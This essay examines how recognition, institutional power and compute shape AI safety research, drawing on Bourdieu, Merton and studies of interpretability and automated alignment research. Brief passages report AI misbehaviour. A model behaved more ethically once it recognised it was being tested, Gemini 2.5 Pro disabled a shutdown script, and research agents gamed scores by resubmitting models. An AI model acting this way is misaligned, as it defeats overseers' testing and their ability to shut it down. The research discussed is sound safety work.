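Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Its interpretability team went further at the end of November, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would choose problems that mattered for safety and use whatever methods worked. Its leader explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

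The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The error fell, but the researchers couldn't say how a lower error was useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected a detector built on a sparse autoencoder to work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally didn't. They still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring a model without knowing what to look for, and they didn't want all ambitious reverse-engineering to stop.

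The DeepMind team seems to have been responding to results more than copying powerful people's tastes. It announced its change seven months after Amodei's essay, and Nanda had built his reputation by reverse-engineering a small network, so he had something to lose by switching. But DeepMind was paying the team's salaries whatever Anthropic's leaders thought. A non-profit halfway through a three-year interpretability grant would have found it harder to change direction.

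The team's new standard has mixed consequences for outsiders. The researchers recommend trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, and point out that this suits people outside the big companies. But because the quirks of toy models and tiny language models may not appear in frontier models, they also want stronger justification for projects that use them, which would have included Nanda's own work on modular arithmetic.

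Nobody seems to have counted how many others followed. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argued that researchers were still finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks compute, and that full understanding remained worth pursuing. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI, but said he was giving a personal opinion. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a position between his and Nanda's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique, reported that its author was seeing DeepMind's view more often, which is weak evidence that the view spread.

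The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. But its list of names includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so it can't be a list of people who changed direction with DeepMind. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic was already doing similar work, with fewer limits on curiosity-driven research.

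Companies' budgets also influence outside researchers. In the discussion below DeepMind's post, one critic quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement to reduce risk". The critic thought much of the field had given up on solving the whole problem. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Shlegeris may be right about where he can do the most good, but his choice of research question depends partly on how little he expects companies to spend.

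### Does serious work need a frontier model?

David Krueger told Transformer that researchers without model access can feel that their work is less relevant. For some questions, they are right.

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. According to Nanda's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's team found the pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Researchers couldn't have discovered this problem by studying a model that can't tell a test from a real task. They also needed access to Sonnet 4.5's internals to reveal misaligned behaviour that the tests hadn't detected.

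*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives two reasons why existing benchmarks may miss dangers in more capable models. Some failures may be too mild in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them, and others may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days.

But research on a frontier model doesn't always need privileged access. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt, as a paying customer could have done, that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

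Open models are often enough to show that a method doesn't work. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model that anyone can download. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they switched to another set of texts. Anyone who interprets neurons in a much larger model now has a reason to check more than one set. Open models can also confirm a surprising result, as they did with emergent misalignment. Such work can correct a mistaken belief about how models learn, though it can't show how often a frontier model will misbehave.

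A requirement can be scientifically justified and still benefit whoever controls access. Suppose a grantmaker will fund research on whether models recognise tests only if the applicant can inspect a frontier model's internals. This is reasonable, since weaker models may not recognise the tests. But every applicant must then go to the same few companies, which can choose whom to help and whose own staff get a head start. That benefit doesn't invalidate the rule, but it would be more worrying if the grantmaker also required a frontier model for a study of whether a statistical method is valid, where the original reason doesn't apply.

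### Anthropic's automated researchers

Even Anthropic did most of its August 2026 study of automated safety research on small open models. In it, Chen and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
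| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Saying something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
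| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the method's score where the other agents could see it. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed. If a model gave honest answers 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

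The best methods improved all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, although even those were far smaller than frontier models.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, though the researchers might have fixed their methods quickly if they had seen those results.

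Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, treats the comparison between Claude agents and human researchers mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. It also prominently reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers 20 per cent. The agents' figure is an average over several runs, and they could keep their best method from each run, while the human figure is an average across ideas. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

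Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from. These agents did no better than the others, and the researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people. But all the agents began by reading research that experienced people had written. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique.

### Two rejected papers

The agents always had a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions without one. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model and a separate budget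 for processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The human reviewers liked the agents' literature reviews and thought their first hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on unconvincing data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that people later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

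These reviewers were close to what Bourdieu meant by peers, since they had worked on the same questions and knew how hard they were. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disclosed this and released the reviews and other records. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults.

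Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons, but anyone who thinks a better model would have succeeded needs the company's help to find out.

### Can compute buy findings?

Researchers can now use compute to produce some findings quite cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model usage charges for each agent in their study, and $150 an hour for each human researcher. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of processors. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier Anthropic study, had also reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Jan Leike, whose team had studied that problem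 at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

Many non-profits could afford $960, and Anthropic has published the code for running the agents. But they would depend on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decides what those models will do and for whom. Outsiders also could not have run another experiment in the study, because they didn't have the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it used. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for this version, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best resulting version closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

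More spending might not have fixed the main problems with the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent in both main runs, but the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement.

Claude also did much of the judging in Anthropic's study. One Claude monitor approved the agents' code, and another confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Having Claude as a judge may be adequate when a benchmark can expose a bad method. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when research is hard to check, an automated programme could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, and so persuade people that a dangerous model is safe.

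The agents in Anthropic's study also couldn't work on a failure without a benchmark. The title of the company's own edition of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits an important qualification that appears in the other edition, "well-characterized". Bourdieu warned that solving problems with proven methods can hide the problems those methods leave out.

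People who write benchmarks therefore have some influence over what automated researchers do, even if they control no compute. Hendrycks, for example, led the work on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and Anthropic's agents had to discard any method that significantly lowered a model's score on it.

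## Whether recognition and power are really separate

Hendrycks's influence through MMLU is hard to place in Bourdieu's scheme. Researchers adopted the test because they found it useful, which sounds like peer recognition. But the test also limited which methods Anthropic's agents could keep, which sounds more like power, although Hendrycks held no post at Anthropic and gave no orders. Other sociologists have described scientific careers without dividing standing into two kinds, and their accounts fit some cases better.

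### Posts as rewards

Robert Merton, who named the Matthew effect, thought science had one kind of reward, recognition from peers. *The social structure of science*, a textbook summary, derives this from norms that he believed all scientists share. Under these norms, findings are common property, and scientists are supposed to work for knowledge, not personal gain. A chemist can't own a reaction she has discovered, but she can get credit for it. The highest reward is having her name attached to the discovery, as with Planck's constant. The Nobel Prize and membership of academies rank next, followed by important positions in scientific institutions and journal editorships, then publication and citation.

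Merton therefore treats posts as a form of recognition, like citations. A scientist given a laboratory to run is being rewarded for good work, and the laboratory also helps her do more of it. Advantages accumulate in this way throughout a career. Harriet Zuckerman, who worked closely with Merton, thought science needed this to make the best use of its resources. She thought the system would malfunction if resources went to people for reasons unrelated to performance, such as religion, or if everyone got the same amount.

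Neel Nanda's career fits this account fairly well, since he published an admired piece of research and Google DeepMind later gave him a team. The Superalignment team's history doesn't fit it, because Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and executives still refused his team much of the compute it asked for. A follower of Merton could call that a malfunction in a system that otherwise runs on merit, but that's an odd description if business decisions usually determine who gets compute.

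### The cycle of credibility

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar offered another account in *Laboratory Life* (1979), based on Latour's observations of a biology laboratory in California. They compared a scientist to an investor. Her past papers give her credibility, which helps her win a grant. She spends the grant on equipment that produces data, then turns the data into articles that bring her more credibility. Money and recognition are both stages in this cycle, and neither is the final goal. In Houssard's summary, academics can't keep the cycle going unless they publish.

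On this view, a safety researcher who joins a frontier laboratory is investing her credibility in better equipment, which she expects to yield data, rather than exchanging one kind of standing for another. Bourdieu's distinction can look artificial here, because if she studies the internals of an unreleased model, she needs the company's permission to make the contribution that her peers will admire. It would be hard to say how much of the resulting paper came from her ability and how much from her access.

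The distinction is also less clear for organisations. *Field, capital, and habitus* (Schirone, 2023), a review of Bourdieu's influence on the statistical study of research, describes scientific capital as something that universities can acquire as well as individuals. A laboratory could presumably acquire it too, by doing careful work for years. A referee who trusts a paper because of the laboratory's name might then be responding to recognition that its researchers have earned together, rather than to the laboratory's power.

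But Latour and Woolgar's investor is mainly concerned with her own credibility cycle, while some people control a stage in everyone else's. A manager who divides processors among forty researchers can keep his power over them without publishing anything. Bourdieu's distinction between recognition and institutional power identifies what is special about his position, though many team leaders both use compute and allocate it, often from the same budget.

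### What should happen to a new team leader

Suppose a respected safety researcher takes a job at a frontier laboratory, where she leads a team and controls its compute. The table shows what to expect under each account. The entries extend the theories, since none of these sociologists was writing about AI companies.

| | Merton | Latour and Woolgar | Bourdieu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post | A reward for her earlier work | An investment of her credibility in equipment | Power over research, of a different kind from her reputation |
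| Her new papers | Better, because she has more resources | More frequent, because she gets data sooner | Better received, partly because colleagues need what she controls |
| If the company stops her publishing | She earns no further recognition | The cycle stops and her credibility runs down | Her recognition stalls but she keeps her power |
| If she leaves | She keeps the recognition she has earned | She must find equipment elsewhere | Colleagues defer to her less, even about unchanged work |

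It is difficult to choose between the accounts by watching people like her, because she was already a good researcher. If her old papers attract more citations after the appointment, Bourdieu could attribute the increase to her new power, and Merton to the Matthew effect.

An executive with no research record would be a better test. Suppose a company puts someone who has spent his career building data centres in charge of compute for safety research. Merton would expect scientists to be polite to him but ignore his opinions about alignment. In Latour and Woolgar's account, researchers would court him as long as he had processors to allocate. Bourdieu would expect that, in a field with little autonomy, some researchers would also begin to describe their projects in the executive's terms and drop questions he thought were pointless, and a few would come to agree with him. No known study has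 followed such a person in AI safety.

### Different rewards for papers and code

Merton's idea of a single currency would be easier to defend if university and company researchers wanted the same things. Houssard looked for signs of this in AI research using Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code. About 80 per cent of the papers in his sample came from purely academic teams, 5 per cent from purely company teams, and the rest from mixed teams. He compared the teams' topics, their publication habits, how they presented their code, and how much attention their papers and code received.

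Academics covered a wider range of topics than company teams and later formally published 23 per cent of their papers, compared with 5 per cent for company teams. Company teams put more effort into making their code usable, with more documentation and examples. Purely academic papers were cited more than purely company ones, but company programs received more stars and copies on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Houssard concludes that academics still treat code as a supplement to the paper. He also cites research suggesting that programmers can earn credibility from code itself in technical and industrial circles. If so, a version of Latour and Woolgar's cycle works without journals.

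The mixed teams chose topics similar to those of company teams and formally published only 14 per cent of their papers. Houssard calls this "asymmetrical convergence", a term earlier sociologists used for universities and companies becoming more alike while the companies get most of the benefit. He suggests that the academics give up some of their own norms in exchange for resources and attention.

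He compared kinds of teams without following them over the years, so his data can't show whether norms changed or anyone gave anything up. An academic who already likes the questions that companies ask will find it easier to get a company co-author, which would produce the same pattern without her changing her mind. The sample also has no separate category for AI safety, and it leaves out research whose code nobody shared, which probably includes much of what companies do. Still, the difference in what the two groups seem to reward is large enough to be a problem for Merton. A researcher who moves from a university to a company may find that her new colleagues care less about her next paper and more about whether they can run her code.

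### One field or several

Bourdieu's two kinds of capital are kinds of standing within a field, so his account works best if AI safety is a field. According to Schirone, the sociologist Gil Eyal argues in "Spaces Between Fields", a chapter of *Bourdieu and Historical Analysis*, that field theory is more useful for studying relations within fields than between them. Schirone links this weakness to Bourdieu's belief that disciplines have an established hierarchy and are relatively autonomous from one another.

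This is a serious objection in the case of AI safety, because a laboratory post carries weight with several groups at once. Suppose the head of a company's safety team speaks to a parliamentary committee. The politicians may listen because of the company's name, an academic because of a paper she wrote as a student, and a philanthropist because she might one day leave and start a non-profit. Paul Christiano's move into government shows that such standing can carry over into other fields. He may have used standing from one field to get a post in another, where the people who appointed him had their own reasons, rather than converting one kind of capital into another within AI safety.

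According to *The social structure of science*, Bourdieu treated the state as a kind of field above the others, which can regulate them and distribute resources within them. He also thought that people with a great deal of capital could use it to gain influence in other fields. These ideas explain how outsiders influence a field, but they are less helpful for an area where the outsiders employ many of the researchers.

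Some evidence suggests that AI safety has its own judges and standards. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge, which examined web forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one community, with shared values and shared ways of deciding what to believe. A student could get her reading list, her career advice and the audience for her first paper from the same people. Transformer similarly describes an intellectual ecosystem that researchers worried about existential risk built outside the universities.

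The study by Ahmed's group interprets four places where one would expect to find that community. It doesn't measure how many people working on AI safety belong to it, and it largely leaves out AI ethics researchers who study harms that existing systems already cause. People judged by the same peers also don't always agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected on many important questions. Such disagreement is consistent with Bourdieu's concept of a field, where people fight over the same stakes.

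The money comes from people with more varied aims. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, counted the field's funding and found that governments overtook philanthropists in about 2023. Investors had also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, on which they expect a return. The post also found that money and scientific attention rarely arrived together. Interpretability received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That seems to contradict the idea that recognition and money are stages of one cycle, but the grant figure excludes the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, which could account for much of the gap.

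AI safety therefore looks like a field on the forums, where members judge each other's arguments by standards they have largely developed themselves. In the laboratories it looks more like an area where machine learning and business overlap. It could still become more independent. SSRC's *How Interdisciplinarity Works* notes that sociology itself emerged from the space between older disciplines, but that such spaces rarely become autonomous. Sociologists can still call an area a "field" when its independence is in doubt. According to Politika, an online encyclopedia of the social sciences, Bourdieu allowed researchers to study an area as if it were separate, provided they also studied how it became separate.

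### Burawoy on the market

Karl Maton calls autonomy the "keystone" of field theory in *A question of autonomy* (2005), so the theory is weakened if Bourdieu misjudged how much autonomy there was. Schirone attributes this objection to the Marxist sociologist Michael Burawoy, who thought Bourdieu considered the modern university more independent of the market than it was.

Burawoy's own argument in *Making Sense of Bourdieu* (2018, also published in Serbian as *Za kritičko (marksističko) prisvajanje Pjera Burdijea*) is broader. He writes that Bourdieu failed to recognise capitalism as a system and therefore exaggerated the power of intellectuals. Burawoy wants to start from the "capitalist university" instead and ask what place intellectuals have in it.

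The essay was a reply to another critic, Dylan Riley, who had noted in *Bourdieu's Class Theory* (2017) that Bourdieu put much of his political energy into defending universities, first from politics and later from the economy. This suggests he thought they were under threat. Bourdieu hadn't overlooked the market, though he may have overestimated how much independence universities had left.

In AI safety, Burawoy's objection matters more for institutions that appear independent of business than for the frontier laboratories, which nobody thinks are independent. A university group may need free use of a company's models, and its students may hope to work for that company. If this affects which work the group's members praise, peer recognition has a commercial element even when no company employee takes part in the judgement. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing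 the study by Ahmed's group, go further. They argue, as quoted by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists appears to limit what mainstream computer science publications can print.

That is probably too strong a description of AI safety, where Betley's group won wide recognition for a finding that embarrassed OpenAI. But a weaker version is plausible, in which researchers can be free to publish unwelcome results and still spend most of their time on questions a company might hire them to answer.

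Burawoy also objects that Bourdieu adds people's economic and cultural capital together to place them in a class, although there is no rate of exchange between the two and so no way to calculate the total. The same difficulty arises with recognition and institutional power. Nobody knows how many citations are worth as much as a team of ten people. One can ask whether a researcher gained more recognition, or more power, this year than last, but not whether she has more power than recognition, because the two have no common unit.

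### Making deployed systems safer

None of these accounts covers in much detail whether a researcher's work does any good outside science. Safety researchers tend to think this is the point of the job, whereas a pure mathematician has no comparable aim outside mathematics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with some of the ways researchers and organisations talk about the field.

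Practical effect can be separate from both recognition and power. If an engineer's filter reduces harmful answers from 20 to 5 in every 100,000 conversations, and the system handles ten million conversations a day, the filter prevents 1,500 harmful answers daily. If a colleague would otherwise have built the same filter three months later, the engineer has prevented about 135,000 harmful answers. She may have no publication from this work and nobody working under her, so in Bourdieu's terms she has gained almost nothing.

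A calculation like this is rarely possible, because it requires knowing what would have happened without her. It could also count a net harm as a benefit, if the filter reassures executives enough to release a more dangerous model. The company usually holds the records an outsider would need to check the result.

Still, a researcher could reasonably take a laboratory post for its practical effect. A paper written outside might reach the right team a year after the model it describes has gone on sale. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers had tested the model. Someone who expects decisions like that to matter more than anything in a journal has a good reason to work at a laboratory, even if she would be better known elsewhere. She also has a reason to want a budget and a say in releases, so we can infer little from her pursuit of power about whether she wants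 it for its own sake.

Bourdieu could reply that people sincerely come to want what their field rewards. AI safety researchers admire colleagues who seem to care about reducing risk, so a person can gain prestige by taking a job to reduce risk, and can gain more if she gives something up to take it. Merton would have agreed with part of this, since he held that science rewards disinterested behaviour and that scientists needn't be unusually selfless by nature.

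Bourdieu's answer fits too many cases. If a researcher joins a laboratory, one can say she wants its power, and if she refuses, one can say she wants the esteem that her colleagues give to people who refuse. Burawoy similarly writes that habitus, Bourdieu's term for the dispositions people acquire in a field, is so hard to identify that one can use it to explain any behaviour.

Choices where prestige and practical effect conflict would reveal more about researchers' motives than asking them would, since those who want prestige have good reason to talk about safety. Some people presumably turn down a well-known research team for a job on abuse filters that they can't publish about or discuss with friends. If many researchers did this and stayed for years, the desire for esteem would be a poor explanation for their choice. They would be hard to find, however, because studies of scientific careers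 mostly start from lists of published papers.

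## What the evidence shows about the sources of prestige

A list of senior posts leaves out widely read independent researchers, so it is no better a starting point than a list of papers. Anyone measuring peer recognition and institutional power separately therefore has to decide whom to count, and that decision can determine much of the result.

### Paris professors before May 1968

For *Homo academicus*, his 1984 book on French universities, Bourdieu drew a random sample of 405 tenured professors, about half of those in the Paris faculties of science, letters, law and medicine. He wanted to describe the university just before the student revolt of May 1968, but he collected most of the data in 1971, when many professors were wary of questionnaires. He relied mainly on written sources and recorded several kinds of capital separately.

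| Kind of capital | Some of the indicators |
|---|---|
| University power | Being a dean, heading an institute, sitting on the national committee that chose tenured professors |
| Scientific power | Running a research organisation or a journal, sitting on a commission of the CNRS |
| Scientific prestige | Scientific honours, translations, invitations to international conferences |
| Intellectual fame | Television appearances, newspaper articles, paperback editions |
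| Political or economic power | Serving on a minister's staff, state decorations, an entry in *Who's Who* |

He counted membership of the Institut de France, which brings together the country's learned academies, as a sign of both university power and scientific prestige. That is reasonable, since membership was an honour and members had great influence over other people's careers, but an indicator that counts towards both can't help to separate them.

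### How correspondence analysis makes a map

Bourdieu used correspondence analysis, a statistical method that turns a large table into a map, to see which attributes went together. *Note on Multiple Correspondence Analysis (MCA)* describes the starting table as one that records each person's answer to each question, chosen from a limited set. For AI safety, the questions might include whether a researcher has a doctorate, has a widely cited paper or controls a compute budget.

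The method places people with similar answers close together and gives more weight to differences on rare attributes. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, 1/p + 1/(1 − p) is added to the square of the distance between them, before averaging over all the questions, where p is the share of people who answered yes. A difference adds 4 on whether someone has a doctorate, if half the sample has one, and about 21 on whether someone controls a compute budget, if only 5 per cent do. A few laboratory leaders could therefore stretch the whole map, so researchers usually leave out answers that very few people gave.

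When there are many questions, representing the distances takes many dimensions. The method first finds the line along which people are most spread out, which becomes the map's main axis, and then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread. A researcher has to name these axes by looking at the attributes at each end and deciding what they have in common, and two researchers might decide differently.

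Wacquant (1990), in *Sociology as Socioanalysis*, admires Bourdieu's use of the method, and notes that Bourdieu checked his results against those of other methods instead of discussing confidence intervals. Readers therefore can't easily tell how much the map would have changed with a different sample of 405 professors. A map of this kind also can't show causes. If professors with many citations also tend to run research teams, either could have led to the other.

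### What Bourdieu found

The four faculties formed a sequence from science through letters and law to medicine. At the medical end, power came mostly from holding posts with control over other posts, while at the science end, standing came mostly from successful research. Some scientists held deanships, but Bourdieu thought their colleagues tended to see administration as a consolation prize.

He then looked more closely at letters and the human sciences, where he thought the two kinds of power were more evenly matched. This time he selected professors at the main Paris institutions who had at least two attributes from a list, because a random sample could easily miss the only holder of a very important position. The list included sitting on the jury of a major competitive examination, belonging to a CNRS commission, helping to edit an intellectual journal and having more than five citations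 in the *Citation Index*, an American record of who cites whom.

The main axis of this map separated professors who controlled entry to the profession, through juries and the appointments committee, from professors with citations, translations or a wider public. In a 1971 interview, a classicist described a colleague near the extreme of the first group. The man sat on every committee that made decisions and had just been re-elected to the CNRS with a huge number of votes, but the classicist thought he had no intellectual prestige and that reading him was a waste of time. Bourdieu calls this a limiting case, and the classicist may have been jealous. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating votes for an office as a measure of esteem.

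Professors who ran research teams were on the same side of the map as those with many citations. The posts that Bourdieu found opposed to recognition were mainly those that decided who could become a professor. A safety team leader at a frontier laboratory both directs research and decides whom to hire, so the French results don't clearly predict where she would be on a map of AI safety.

Bourdieu also observed that scientific prestige is much more stable than university power. He mentions two historians. Ernest Labrousse gave up his positions of power and had only his scientific prestige left, which put him near the edge of the map. Pierre Renouvin, who had controlled most appointments in his subject for decades, dropped off the map after giving up his posts in 1964. This fits the idea that power belongs to the post, but it is partly a result of Bourdieu's rule that a professor needed two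 attributes to be included. A historian could disappear from the map on retirement even if his colleagues thought as highly of him as ever.

In *Homo academicus and the analysis of intellectual fields*, the philosopher and sociologist Moreno Pestaña accepts that posts indicate power, since a university's vice-chancellor has more influence than a head of department. He doubts that citations measure scientific worth equally well, because some important thinkers had little recognition in their own day. He also points out that Bourdieu learned little about people who had none of the attributes on his list and might have wanted something else from university life. In AI safety, such people would include the engineer with the abuse filter.

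### Swiss biologists from 1957 to 2000

Benz and Bühlmann (2024), in *Structural Power and Epistemologies in the Scientific Field*, used the same method on biology professors in Switzerland. They included every full and associate professor in 1957 (45), 1980 (176) and 2000 (221). They built the map from the 1980 professors and placed those from 1957 and 2000 on it, so its axes describe the divisions among professors in 1980.

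The scientific resources in their study were major prizes, a postdoctoral stay at an elite institution, work at a specialised research centre and a full rather than associate professorship. The "extra-scientific" resources included serving as rector or dean and sitting on a government expert committee or the council of the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main research funder. They recorded time spent abroad separately. Counting a full professorship as a scientific resource is debatable, because it is a post as well as a sign of scientific success.

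The main axis separated professors with a lot of recognition from those with little. A seat on the research council contributed 21 per cent of this axis and major prizes 19 per cent, and both lay at the high-recognition end. Rectors and deans were important only on the other axis, opposite people who had trained abroad or worked at research centres. Among these biologists, then, power over grants went with recognition, while running a faculty was largely unrelated to it.

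Benz and Bühlmann recorded whether each professor had ever won a prize or sat on the research council, so a map made from their records can't show which came first. The council may have chosen biologists who had already won prizes, or a seat on it may have helped them win one. If a similar map of AI safety placed compute budgets next to highly cited papers, it couldn't show which came first either.

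What a post indicates can also change over time. In Benz and Bühlmann's data, 60 per cent of the professors of 1957 served as rector or dean at some point, compared with 16 per cent of those of 2000. The share with a major prize fell much less, from 20 to 17 per cent. Biologists may have lost interest in administration, but there were also almost five times as many professors, and a faculty needs only one dean at a time. AI safety has also grown quickly, so "team leader" may have meant something quite different in 2021 than in 2026.

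Recognition and power differed greatly between subjects. In 1980 about 27 per cent of functional biologists, who study mechanisms such as those inside cells, had a major prize, and 16 per cent had sat on the research council. For evolutionary biologists both figures were 2 per cent. (One sentence in the article states that evolutionary biologists had more scientific capital, but this contradicts the article's data.) Molecular biology had received large amounts of public money since the 1950s. Among biologists as a whole, power and recognition would therefore go together partly because both were concentrated in a favoured subject. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to compare an interpretability researcher at a laboratory with a university theorist and attribute the difference in their standing to their employers.

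### Industry's share of AI research

The best-known figures on companies' resources in AI come from a 2023 article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Houssard cites it for the finding that companies produced all ten of the largest models, and for his figure that 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into industry. For comparison, he cites research on another field, where 40 per cent of doctoral students from a highly industrialised laboratory did so. He also cites studies that found papers by companies, alone or with universities, at the top of the citation rankings. The AI figures are several years old and cover AI as a whole.

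More recent studies don't update Ahmed's figures because they measured other things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by the largest technology companies were cited more than others but were also more insular. If authors with company funding mostly cite each other, a high citation count shows less about what the rest of the field thinks.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found only 23 to 37 AI preprints written jointly by academics and company researchers for every 100 that would be expected if authors teamed up at random. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some papers whose authors' employers were unknown turned out to be joint work. Joint papers have become more common, but only about as fast as AI papers in general. The two groups have therefore not merged, and a researcher could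 be well known in one but not in the other.

Companies' large share of people, compute and citations does not show that prestige is concentrated there too. If companies employed 70 of every 100 researchers and received 70 of every 100 citations, the average company researcher would be cited as often as the average academic. A company's totals also include many little-known people, and its best-known scientist may have no say in who gets processors.

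Researchers also cite work for reasons other than admiration. Someone who tests a method on a company's model will usually cite the report that introduced the model. Compute helps companies produce models that other people need, but citations of those models don't by themselves show that people trust the judgement of whoever controls the compute.

### Safety papers at eleven institutions

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful figures on AI safety by employer. The researchers collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 1,178 about safety and reliability. Six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington) produced 795 of these, about two thirds, and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced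 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities.

The difference is also large in generative AI as a whole, for which Strauss and colleagues give fuller figures. They split credit for each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors got half of each.

| Generative AI papers, 2020 to early 2025 | Six universities | Five companies |
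|---|---|---|
| Papers, after dividing up shared ones | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Google DeepMind received 58 per cent of the companies' citations. Citation averages depend heavily on a few famous papers, so they show little about the typical company researcher. Companies may also publish only their more interesting results, while university students usually want to publish whatever they have finished.

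What citations show about prestige in AI safety depends largely on how safety is defined. Strauss and colleagues included any research that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help classify the papers. Their alignment category covers fine-tuning and learning from human feedback, so a paper on making a chatbot follow instructions could count as safety research, and people with no interest in safety would cite it to build chatbots. Such citations are a form of peer recognition, but from machine-learning researchers in general. Defining AI safety as research on preventing catastrophes would produce a different list of papers, and possibly a different ranking.

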